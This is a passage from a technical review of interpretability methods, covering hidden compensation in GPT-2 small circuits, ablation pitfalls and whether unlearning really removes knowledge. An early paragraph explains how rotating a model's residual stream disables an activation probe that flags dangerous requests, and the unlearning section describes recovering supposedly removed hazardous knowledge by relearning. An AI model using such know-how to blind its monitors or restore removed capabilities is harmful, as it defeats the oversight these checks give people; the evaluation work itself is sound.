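Internal changes don't affect a model's behaviour if its outputs stay the same on every possible input. Pruning relies on some weights being dispensable, and it would be odd to call their removal harmful in itself. But there are three reasons to care about internal changes even when all the test results stay the same.

One reason to measure internal damage is that the model may be damaged again later. In Pythia-410M, for example, the loss of name retrieval affected the output only when Gupta and colleagues also froze the heads that compensated for it. If compression caused a similar loss and later fine-tuning weakened the compensating heads, the fine-tuning could appear to cause damage that compression had already done. An engineer who knew that the model had lost spare capacity would have a reason to fine-tune it carefully.

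Another reason to measure damage inside the model is that tests cover only a small part of what people ask. At their best 4-bit settings, the models that Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested each lost 43 to 51% of the answers that none of the other three models knew. They lost 6 to 9% of the answers that all the others knew, except for Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 19%. The damage reached the output, but a test of widely known facts would have missed most of it. An internal measurement could in principle draw attention to such losses before anyone thinks of a question that exposes them.

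The third reason applies even if no output ever changes. People build tools on a model's activations, such as a probe that raises an alarm when the model processes a request for dangerous information. Suppose an engineer rotates the residual stream and adjusts all the weights that read from it or write to it. If the engineer also handles the rescaling steps suitably, the model computes exactly the same outputs as before. The model has lost nothing, but the old probe now reads the wrong direction, so the alarm no longer works.

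Smaller changes may also affect these tools. If a feature's activations in the rounded model correlate at 0.7 with the original ones, they share only about half of their variance. An alarm with a threshold chosen for the original model might then miss dangerous requests or flag too many harmless ones. Whether it does depends on how clearly the feature separates the two, so someone has to test the alarm on the rounded model. For the same reason, an explanation of how the original model produces an answer may not hold for its compressed copy.

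### Requirements for a good damage metric

A damage metric needs a null baseline, which is the score it gives when nothing important has changed. Duan checked the Gemma and Pythia pipelines by comparing each original model with itself, which should show no damage, and verified on Pythia that every correlation was 1. This check rules out errors in the code, but it can't show how far the correlations would fall after a harmless change. A better baseline would include runs on different hardware, or noise that has no measurable effect on any task. For methods that train a new SAE, the baseline must also include a new SAE trained on the unchanged model, because its features may not match those of the original SAE either.

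The metric also has to be calibrated on known damage, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether a CKA of 0.95 or a survival rate of 81% is alarming. They can delete a feature whose role they understand and check how much the score changes. The direct-effect deficit provides a scale in logits for this test, and ablating a component along with its backups can show whether the damaged part was needed. The calibration should cover different kinds of error, since equal amounts of noise and deletion can have very different effects.

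Most importantly, the metric should predict failures that the researcher hasn't yet seen. Xu and colleagues found that the mean PCA distance right after unlearning distinguished models that later regained their accuracy from one that didn't, though across only three learning rates. Labiosa and colleagues looked for the best layers in which to train a small correction for typing errors, and two measures based on the original model's weights and gradients seemed to identify them in three models. But when they used these measures to choose layers in Qwen2.5-7B before running the test, the measures picked layers 8 to 11, which turned out to be the worst choice and lowered accuracy on corrupted questions by 7.8 percentage points.

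Perplexity predicts lost answers better than its reputation suggests. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared pairs of quantization settings within each of four models. In 33 of 34 pairs, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more answers to factual questions, although perplexity understated the size of the losses. An internal metric is worth the extra computation if it ranks the settings better, estimates the losses more accurately or detects problems that perplexity misses. Neither Duan nor Borobia and colleagues tested whether feature survival predicts lost answers better than perplexity does.

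## Does a small drop after ablation show that a component is unnecessary?

In a necessity test, researchers ablate a component and take a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs it and a small drop as evidence that it doesn't. The inference from a small drop assumes that the other components behave as they did before the ablation, but in self-repair they change to compensate for the missing one.

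Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the Mary and John task after they ablated any single MLP layer except the first, but not after they ablated all eleven later MLP layers together. Each of the eleven single ablations suggests that a layer is unnecessary, yet the model needs some of those layers.

### Two heads that can replace each other

Suppose heads A and B both send a signal to a later component, which adds at most 2 logits to the correct answer. Let $a$ be 1 if head A is intact and 0 if it is ablated, and define $b$ the same way for head B. The later component could combine the two signals in several ways, and the table shows how many logits the answer loses in each case.

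| How the signals combine | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: $2\max(a,b)$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AND: $2ab$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum: $a+b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With an OR, either head is enough, so ablating one has no effect, although ablating both removes the full 2 logits. With an AND, ablating either head removes the full 2 logits, so adding the two effects would give 4. The single effects add up to the right total only if the component sums its inputs.

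Ablating A and B together would reveal that either one is enough, but the researcher first has to think of testing that pair. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and larger sets quickly become too numerous to test.

### The circuit for the Mary and John task

The best-known example of hidden backups comes from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Its 26 attention heads find the names in a sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

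| Class of heads | What they do in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | Use that copied information to detect the repetition in another way |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Carry the signal to the last token, where it keeps the name movers from attending to "John" |
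| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | Also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | Mostly start copying "Mary" once the name movers are gone |

To find these heads, they worked backwards from the logits with a method they call path patching. It replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along chosen paths, leaving the head's effect along other paths unchanged. They first patched the direct paths from each head to the logits, which identified three name movers and two negative name movers. Then they patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, and continued towards the start of the network.

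They also tested whether the name movers copy names. They took the vector for a name early in the network, passed it through a head's weights and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. This happened more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching in the damaged model, picked the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect on the answer, and named them backup name movers. These heads behave differently from one another in the intact model, where four closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two favour "John".

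### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of whether a set of heads is the right circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the heads in $C$ work normally and all others output averages, and let $M$ be the full model.

A circuit $C$ is faithful to the model $M$ if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $F$ is the logit difference. The 26-head circuit had a gap of 0.46, so it achieved 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1, so it looks better if judged by faithfulness alone.

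The completeness test is meant to catch that omission. A circuit is complete if it keeps behaving like the model when both lose the same heads, so that

$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. In the OR example, a circuit that contains only head A is perfectly faithful. But if $K$ is head A, the circuit loses its 2 logits while the model keeps them, because the model still has head B.

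"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether its 26-head circuit was complete by removing the same subset of heads, $K$, from the circuit and the full model, then measuring the gap between their logit differences. Testing every subset would take about 67 million comparisons, so the paper used a sample. The gap was small when $K$ was a random subset or a whole class of heads. But a search for bad cases, which added one head at a time to $K$, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails its hardest completeness test. The subsets responsible mixed heads from several classes and were hard to interpret.

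A circuit is minimal if every head $v$ in it matters for at least some subset $K$ of the other heads:

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)| \text{ is large for some } K .$$

This requirement is weaker than the ordinary necessity test because it lets the researcher remove other heads first, so a backup head can pass even if removing it from the intact model changes nothing. All 26 heads passed, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

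### Conditional co-ablation

The minimality test can confirm that a suspected backup matters but doesn't help find one. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned the same idea into a search method called CoAx. The researcher supplies a primary set of components already known to do the job, and CoAx searches for others that become more important when that set is ablated.

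They tested it on the name movers in GPT-2 small, where the intact logit difference on their prompts was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of the separate drops | Drop when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Neither group seems very important alone. Ablating both together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the eleven separate drops, which is what an OR would produce. But about half of the original logit difference survives, so the OR is incomplete.

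The heads' direct contributions changed much more than the small drops suggest. In the intact model, the name movers contributed 2.52 logits towards "Mary" over "John". Removing them raised the backups' contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The total from the remaining 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39, partly because the negative name movers in that group subtract less after the ablation. The backups, which Gong and colleagues credit with the compensation, therefore account for only about half of the repair.

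### How CoAx scores a head

CoAx compares four runs of the model for each candidate head $u$ and primary set $S$:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits $z_0$.
2. Ablate only $u$. The logits change by $\delta_u = z_0 - z_u$.
3. Ablate only $S$ and record the logits $z_S$.
4. Ablate both. The additional change caused by $u$ is $\delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S\cup u}$.

The score is the growth in the size of the candidate's effect,

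$$\text{score}(u) = E(\delta_{u|S}) - E(\delta_u), \qquad E(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_0(i)\,(v_i - \bar v)^2 ,$$

where $p_0$ is the intact model's next-token distribution and $\bar v$ is the average of $v$ under that distribution. $E$ is therefore a variance. A change that raises all logits equally counts for nothing, since it leaves the probabilities alone, and changes to very unlikely tokens count for little. The researcher doesn't need to specify the correct answer.

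Subtracting the effect in the intact model distinguishes backup heads from heads that are important with or without the primary set. A head that moves the logits a lot in both cases scores near zero, while a backup scores high.

The first and third runs are the same for every candidate. CoAx needs 283 runs in addition to the intact one for the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, about twice as many as ordinary single ablation. CoAx took six minutes on one GPU for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

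### Why a perfect backup is invisible in the intact model

Gong and colleagues also proved that some backups can't be found by any method that looks at each component's importance in the intact model alone. Their proof constructs a backup and an irrelevant head for which all the usual measurements agree. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is gone. Let $b$ be the backup's activation, which is 1 unless someone ablates it, and let the logits be

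$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,b\,\big]\,w ,$$

where $w$ is the push towards the right answer. With the primary set present, $q = 1$ and the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ is. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is $(1-q)w = 0$. An irrelevant head that appears nowhere in the formula can have the same activation, the same zero gradient and the same zero effect.

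Removing the primary set makes $q = 0$, and the logits become $z_{\text{base}} + b\,w$. The backup now supplies the entire push, so ablating it removes $w$, while ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

The proof covers measurements of a single component's activation, gradient and ablation effect, but not relations between components, which are quite informative in GPT-2 small.

### How well CoAx finds the known backups

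To test the method, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 other heads and checked how high the eight documented backups placed. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking scores 0.5.

One of their baselines was AtP*, a refinement of attribution patching. Attribution patching multiplies each component's activation by the gradient of the logit difference, which estimates every ablation's effect from one forward and one backward pass. If later components compensate, the direct and indirect parts of that gradient can cancel. The version of AtP* they used repeats the calculation once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, so the cancellation can't hide a component in every pass. That takes 12 passes in GPT-2 small.

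| Ranking method | Measured in | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP* | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of the ablation effect | Model without the name movers | 0.758 |
| AtP*, change between the two | Both | 0.938 |
| CoAx | Both | 0.941 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since AtP* does about as well as CoAx when it makes the same comparison. An AUC of 0.941 is less impressive than it sounds because only eight of the 141 heads count as correct. Four of the eight heads CoAx ranked highest were documented backups, as were six of its top 20.

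The ranking depends on which heads the researcher removes. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in harm to the task and in how far they moved the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC averaged about 0.40, so CoAx doesn't merely pick heads that become important after any damage of that size. With the name movers as the primary set, the AUC stayed high when the researchers froze the rescaling in LayerNorm (0.983) and when they used means or resampled values instead of zeros (0.974 and 0.961).

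Two methods without ablation did about as well, though. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attend to "Mary" from the last token gave 0.96. The second method requires knowing how a name mover behaves. Still, a researcher can detect these real backups fairly well in the intact model by looking at more than their effect on the output.

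### From a list of backups to a fuller circuit

A head can grow more influential after an ablation without repairing anything. To test for repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then froze CoAx's top eight heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the documented backups and 0.27 when they froze random heads.

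They then returned to completeness. The full model loses little when its name movers are removed, and a complete circuit should lose equally little. A circuit without backups differed from the model's response by 0.47 logits, and adding CoAx's eight heads reduced this gap to 0.24. The documented circuit had a gap of 0.30. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects in the damaged model instead reduced the gap to 0.18, but only one of them was a documented backup, so a small gap on this test doesn't prove that the heads are the right ones.

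A stricter test removes the name movers together with either the heads CoAx chose or the documented backups, then compares the results. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads. This is a loose match, because removing the documented heads lowers the average logit difference by only 1.30 in total, although Gong and colleagues call the match close. The next-token distributions agreed better, with a KL divergence of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

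Researchers have a list of documented backups only for this circuit, so the evidence elsewhere is indirect. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues tested four primary sets, each with three kinds of prompt, and correlated each head's CoAx score with how much it contributed to the repair. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged 0.12, which is far too weak to identify individual backups.

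They also tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on copying repeated sequences. In each model, removing the four strongest induction heads plus ten heads selected by CoAx did between 1.9 and 22 times as much harm as removing the same four plus ten random heads. But random heads are a weak baseline. Removing the next ten induction heads did more harm than removing CoAx's ten in three of the eight models, and so did removing the ten heads that ranked highest on single ablation in the intact model. Averaged over model families, AtP* did slightly better than CoAx. So the evidence that conditioning on a primary set finds backups that simpler methods miss comes mainly from the Mary and John circuit.

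CoAx also works only if the researcher has already found at least one primary head, because otherwise there is no set to remove. One correct name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the AUC to 0.74.

### Holding later components fixed

Another remedy is to measure the direct effect, which doesn't require searching for backups. The name movers directly contribute 2.52 logits, although removing them causes a drop of only 0.28.

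The measurement misses any effect a component has through other components. The S-inhibition heads, for example, write almost nothing towards either name. They matter because they steer the name movers' attention, so a test that holds the name movers fixed would make them look useless. Path patching can recover such effects by letting chosen components respond, but the researcher has to choose those components, and the number of possible paths grows rapidly with depth.

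Reading a component's contribution directly from the logits also becomes less reliable the further the component is from the output. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is why previous studies found compensating components only in late layers. If so, earlier layers may also contain compensating components that the standard method missed.

### Searching for AND and OR structure

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, search for the combinations instead of starting from a known set of heads. They run each test in two directions, called noising and denoising. Noising is ordinary ablation with values from an altered prompt. Denoising starts from the run on the altered prompt and restores one signal to its normal value.

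In the OR example, noising either head changes nothing, but denoising either head restores the full 2 logits. In the AND example, noising either head destroys the answer, while denoising only one head restores nothing because the other is still missing. Both procedures detect signals that add together. A connection that only denoising detects is therefore part of an OR, one that only noising detects is part of an AND, and one that both detect is part of a sum.

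Most automatic methods for finding circuits use only noising. Some test connections one after another and delete those that seem unnecessary. If either of two connections is enough to produce a behaviour (an OR), these methods delete the first one they test and then have to keep the other. The order of the tests determines which one they keep, so two runs can produce different circuits for the same behaviour.

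Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising in three existing search methods and applied them to GPT-2 small. With the same number of connections, removing the combined circuit hurt the model more than removing a circuit found by noising alone, which suggests that fewer backup paths remained outside it. The circuits also varied less between runs. In the Mary and John circuit, inputs to an AND usually came from heads with different functions, while inputs to an OR nearly always came from heads with the same function, which fits the idea that those heads are interchangeable copies.

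The method adds little computation because each test runs only twice, rather than once for every possible combination. But it works well only if both searches keep about the same number of connections. Otherwise, it labels ordinary sums as ANDs or ORs. The proportions of the three types also depended on the search method. One found nearly equal numbers of each, while another found far more sums, so these proportions can't all describe the same model.

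Denoising is also a problem for backups that are nearly inactive in the intact model, because it restores a head's output from the normal run. The eight backup name movers contributed only 0.57 logits in that run, but 1.68 after the name movers were removed, so restoring their normal outputs would understate what they can do. Denoising is best at finding two paths that are active at the same time.

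### Harm caused by the replacement value

Compensation makes a component look less important than it is. Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance, because later layers may fail on inputs unlike those they normally see. Pochinkov and colleagues distinguish two ways that ablating a neuron can cause harm: the neuron no longer supplies information about the prompt, and its replacement value may push the residual stream outside its usual range.

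Comparing constants can partly separate these sources. Replacing a neuron's value with any constant removes all of its information about the prompt, so any difference in harm between two constants must come from the values themselves. Pochinkov and colleagues propose using the neuron's most common value, which they call peak ablation. In their test on Mistral 7B, zeros lowered accuracy from 60% to 48%, while peak values lowered it only to 51%. At least a quarter of the harm from zeros therefore came from the choice of zero. But in RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, zeros did less harm than peak values once 90% of the neurons were ablated.

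Ahmad and colleagues give a formula for how far a replacement pushes the signal towards the wrong answer. On their scale from +1 (intact) to −1 (reversed), replacing a neuron's activation with $v$ puts the signal at

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a'-a ,$$

where $a$ is the activation on the prompt and $a'$ is the activation on a matching prompt with the opposite answer. Suppose that $a = 3$ and $a' = 1$. The midpoint is 2, so replacing the activation with 2 removes the signal exactly. Zero gives $\lambda = -2$, which is twice as far in the wrong direction as the opposite prompt would push it. If the two activations were 2.2 and 1.8, zero would give $\lambda = -10$. The neuron then carries very little information about the answer, but zeroing it could do a lot of damage.

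The replacement value used in ablation affects which components end up in a circuit. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports notable differences between the circuits found with mean ablation and zero ablation in a small model trained on string operations, even where the zero-ablated circuits performed the task faithfully.

Optimal ablation is the most systematic answer to this problem. It searches for the constant that does the least harm on average,

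$$v^* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss with the component's output set to } v\big] ,$$

and treats the remaining harm as the component's importance. No other constant can do less damage to the same prompts, so this removes as much of the avoidable harm as any constant can. It requires a separate optimization for every component or set of components. It also does nothing about backups. If either of two heads suffices, the best constant for one of them will show no harm, just as zero would.

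### Ablations chosen by an adversary

A researcher who can't ablate every combination of components can search for the one whose ablation does the most harm. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use such a search in their method for decomposing a model's weights. They decomposed 24 weight matrices of a small language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces. Each piece detects one direction in a matrix's input and writes one direction in its output, and the pieces add up to nearly the original weights.

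For every token, a separate network predicts each piece's importance as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. The method may then multiply the piece by any factor from $g$ to 1. A piece with $g = 1$ has to stay as it is, while one with $g = 0$ can be left alone, weakened or removed. Training penalises the number of important pieces and requires the model's output to stay the same under these changes. The method picks some factors at random and others adversarially, using gradients to find the combination that changes the output most.

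This requirement is much stricter than checking the output once with all the unimportant pieces removed. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, but the adversary can remove just one, so both must count as important. The requirement also rules out the mistake in the OR example, because the adversary would remove both pieces if both counted as unimportant.

Adversarial ablation protects against concluding that neither piece matters, but it may still miss the backup. The decomposition can pass the adversarial test by marking only one of the two pieces as important, and the penalty for marking pieces as important favors this. The resulting list of pieces that could do the job may therefore be incomplete.

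On average, the model needed 205 pieces per token, about 2% of the active ones. With random factors, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84. The adversary was far more effective, and its success depended on how long it searched.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 320 steps, the adversary had found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose ablation wrecked the output. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the decomposition not robust enough, but they don't think it should have to withstand every attack. Parts of a network that a prompt doesn't use still produce a little interference, and a strong enough adversary can combine many of these tiny effects to change the output. A method required to withstand such attacks might label almost everything important. They suggest requiring robustness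 to the ablations that people are likely to perform, which is sensible but doesn't settle how much robustness is enough.

### What a null result supports

If ablating a component hardly changes the output, the model can do without it on the tested prompts, as long as everything else is in place. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to remove only that component, provided the prompts were representative. A small drop with a crude replacement such as zero is usually stronger evidence that the model can do without the component than a small drop with an optimal constant, because the model still worked despite an abnormal input.

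The intact model may still use a component whose ablation causes only a small drop. GPT-2 small still favours "Mary" after losing its three name movers, even though they supplied most of the evidence for that name before the ablation. Before claiming that a component plays no part in a behaviour, a researcher should at least measure its direct effect on the output and its influence on later components that affect the output directly.

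Small drops from separate ablations also don't show that the components can be removed together. The name movers looked dispensable as a group, and so did the backups, but removing both groups caused a drop more than twice the sum of the two separate drops. Anyone who plans to delete several components therefore needs to test removing them all at once.

### What a positive result supports

A large drop after ablation shows that the rest of the model didn't compensate for that particular intervention. Compensation can't explain a large drop, so in this respect it is safer evidence than a small one. But the drop may exaggerate the component's contribution, and it doesn't show what the component does. For example, removing a component that every computation depends on will also ruin performance on the task under study.

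*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing the whole circuit reduced accuracy to 0% for 69 of 75 circuits in Pythia models and to 0.44% for the other six. Nothing outside those circuits could take over under that ablation. Accuracy of 0% doesn't by itself show that a circuit is specific to its task, because a model that had stopped working altogether would also score 0%.

Two kinds of control help to interpret a drop in performance. If the drop persists with several replacement values within the component's normal range, abnormal input is a less likely cause. The damage is specific if removing equally many other components at similar depth does little harm, or if the model still predicts unrelated text as before. Even then, the component may not store or produce the answer. For example, the S-inhibition heads are essential to the Mary and John circuit, but they direct the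 name movers' attention.

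## Does an unlearned model still hold what it no longer says?

Unlearning can change a model's answers while leaving most of what produced them inside the model, the reverse of the mismatch that ablation can cause. This matters to people who have asked a company to delete their data. It also matters to developers who remove hazardous knowledge from a model and then publish its weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the model further to try to recover that knowledge.

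### How unlearning methods work

Most methods minimise a loss with a forget term and a retain term,

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}} ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance. The retain term can be ordinary training on the retain set, or a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model's predictions there. Xu and colleagues sort the main methods into families by their forget term.

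Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, making the text in the forget set less and less probable. It has no natural stopping point because a log-probability can fall without limit. The model can also lose its general language ability in the process.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the same text as an answer that the model should avoid. With $\rho$ for the text's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original, the usual forget term is

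$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+\rho^{\beta})\big] .$$

Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2\rho^{\beta}/(1+\rho^{\beta})$. This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks as the text becomes less probable. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to 0.18 once the probability is a tenth of its starting value, so the updates shrink before they ruin the model.

Random-label methods train the model on the forget set with wrong answers drawn at random. Steering methods instead change the model's activations. The best known, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the activations for forget-set text in a random direction. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yamashita, Ito and colleagues, 2025) uses a more meaningful target, based on sparse autoencoder features that distinguish names the model knows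 from names it doesn't. The method trains the model until "Stephen King" activates these features much as an invented name would.

### What the usual scores can miss

Developers usually want low accuracy on the forget set and high accuracy on the retain set. Low accuracy on the forget set may mean that the knowledge is gone, that the model suppresses it, or that the model has stopped working. Zero accuracy on the forget set is often the wrong target. For example, one forget set that Xu and colleagues used consists of arXiv abstracts and computer code, and a model trained on other abstracts and code would still predict much of it correctly.

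A high retain score covers only the abilities that the retain set happens to test.

Many studies also use a membership inference test, which uses the model's probabilities to guess whether a text was in the training data. Xu and colleagues show that this test can be badly misleading. After 100 aggressive rounds of gradient ascent and a short relearning run, it separated forget texts from retain texts better than it had in the original model (an AUC of 0.75 versus 0.71). Yet the model could do almost nothing, and its accuracy on the forget set was 2%. The test could still separate the two sets because relearning had raised the probabilities of the forget texts faster than those of the retain texts.

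### A single request

In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues followed unlearning with a relearning test, a short fine-tuning run that measures how quickly supposedly removed knowledge returns. They first applied a single unlearning request to Yi-6B, using three versions of gradient ascent, two of NPO, and random labels.

Plain gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate, and lowered accuracy on the retain set by 11 to 16 points. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty lowered forget accuracy to between 66% and 71%, which then recovered to about 77%, as mentioned earlier.

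Accuracy with random labels also ended up at about 77%, but that recovery means little because random labels had only lowered it to between 74% and 78%. Gradient ascent had changed very little inside the model, where PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1 in nearly every layer.

### A hundred requests in a row

A company would receive deletion requests continually and apply each one to an already altered model. Xu and colleagues imitated this by unlearning up to 100 sets of data one after another. The table shows results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B at three learning rates. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

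| Learning rate, relative to the lowest | Forget / retain accuracy after unlearning | Forget / retain accuracy after relearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Mean PCA distance after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8% / 14.4% | 80.8% / 65.2% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 | 9.1% / 6.2% | 80.0% / 65.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0% / 0% | 2.1% / 1.8% | 133 | 105 |

Judged by their scores after unlearning, the last two models are both ruined. One of them recovers completely and the other hardly at all.

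Xu and colleagues classify such outcomes by two questions, whether the retain set suffers too and whether relearning restores accuracy on the forget set.

| | Forget accuracy returns | Forget accuracy stays low |
|---|---|---|
| Retain accuracy collapses as well | Reversible, catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |
| Retain accuracy holds up | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, non-catastrophic |

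The bottom right cell is the goal of unlearning. The boundaries between cells are loose, because Xu and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, and one of their examples fits poorly. They describe six NPO requests at a high learning rate as reversible and non-catastrophic, but forget accuracy fell from 78.9% to 71.6% and was still 71.2% after relearning. Relearning also lowered the score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 71.7% to 59.4%.

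Unlearning mathematics in Qwen-2.5-7B produced the same contrast. Six unlearning requests using gradient ascent at the lowest learning rate cut its GSM8K score from 80.1% to zero, and relearning raised it to 83.2%. After 100 requests at a slightly higher rate, the score was zero both before and after relearning. Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B also recovered fully from gradient ascent at a low learning rate, but stayed below 5% at a high one.

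### Remembering or learning again

When fine-tuning on the forget set restores accuracy, the model may be recovering old knowledge or learning the material again. To distinguish between these, Xu and colleagues retrained a Yi-6B model that gradient ascent had reduced to 0% accuracy, using different data that was in total as large as the forget set.

| Amount of relearning data | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated text |
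|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

A model can't learn the contents of particular abstracts from unrelated text, so a return to 65.7% is much better evidence that something survived. However, this model had also lost its general abilities, and predicting an abstract depends mostly on those. Fine-tuning a model that never saw the forget set would show what score to expect without any surviving memory, but Xu and colleagues had no such model for comparison.

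In some runs, relearning raised forget accuracy above its original level, up to 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have strengthened the relevant features. A simpler explanation is that the model had trained on the same text again.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a cleaner test. The evaluator unlearns the whole forget set, fine-tunes the model on one part of it and measures accuracy on the other part. If the facts in the two parts are independent, the fine-tuning can't have taught the answers. The paper cites 2024 work by Deeb and Roger in which this kind of fine-tuning recovered more than 88% of the knowledge.

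Methods that change a model's weights little or not at all can miss knowledge that is still easy to restore. Xu and colleagues took a model with 0% forget accuracy and tried paraphrased questions, a jailbreak prompt, five worked examples in the prompt, and rounding the weights to 4 bits. None of these raised forget accuracy above 0.03%, while relearning raised it to 78.2%.

### Small changes near the output

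Xu and colleagues explain why forgetting is often reversible by treating the network as a chain of weight matrices. Unlearning changes each matrix from $W_i$ to $W_i + E_i$. Multiplying out the chain gives terms with a single $E_i$, terms with two, and so on. If the changes are small, the terms with a single $E_i$ dominate, and a change in the last layer doesn't affect the features in earlier layers. When many layers change by large amounts, the terms with several $E_i$ accumulate and the features drift.

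A tiny change near the output can stop a model from giving a correct answer. Suppose the correct token's logit is 3 higher than that of the only alternative, which gives it a probability of 95%. Changing the unembedding to lower that logit by 6 reduces the probability to 5% but leaves every activation before the unembedding unchanged. Relearning the answer only requires undoing that change.

This argument explains how suppression can happen but doesn't establish that it happened in Yi-6B. It fits the single requests, which left the activations nearly unchanged, but fits the long sequences less well. In the relearning comparison, the model's mean PCA distance from the original was 31.7 after unlearning and 2.2 after relearning on the whole forget set. Its internal features had evidently moved quite far and then back.

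The internal metrics did separate the extreme cases. After 100 requests at the highest learning rate, CKA stayed low even after relearning, and the Fisher information of the weights had fallen permanently, so the loss responded less to changes in the weights. But no single distance marks where recovery becomes impossible for all models. Qwen3-14B recovered to 77% from a distance of 40, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct recovered to only 44% from a distance of 1.3.

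### The case that seemed irreversible

Xu and colleagues applied 50 requests to each model and found one method that seemed to achieve targeted, lasting removal. It combines gradient ascent and retain-set training with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the most influential weights.

| Model | Relearning data | Forget accuracy: original, unlearned, relearned | Retain accuracy: original, unlearned, relearned |
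|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | Retain set, half the usual amount | 78.9%, 37.8%, 46.9% | 65.5%, 55.9%, 58.3% |
| Yi-6B, higher learning rate | Unrelated text | 78.9%, 27.8%, 31.5% | 65.5%, 51.4%, 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unrelated text | 78.3%, 48.5%, 53.2% | 63.0%, 56.5%, 59.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Unrelated text | 76.4%, 42.6%, 49.8% | 63.5%, 53.5%, 56.2% |

Xu and colleagues call this "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is justified because they never tried relearning on the forget set. In their other experiments, a tenth of that set restored most of the accuracy. The half-sized retain set is also a weak test, since 60% of the usual amount had restored only 45% accuracy in a model that could recover completely.

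The results with unrelated text are more impressive. The same kind of data had restored the model damaged by plain gradient ascent to 65.7%, but it barely helped here. However, removal also lowered retain accuracy by 6 to 14 points.

### Reading the answer from hidden states

Relearning changes the model under test. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) instead kept the unlearned model fixed and trained decoders to extract the forgotten answers from its activations.

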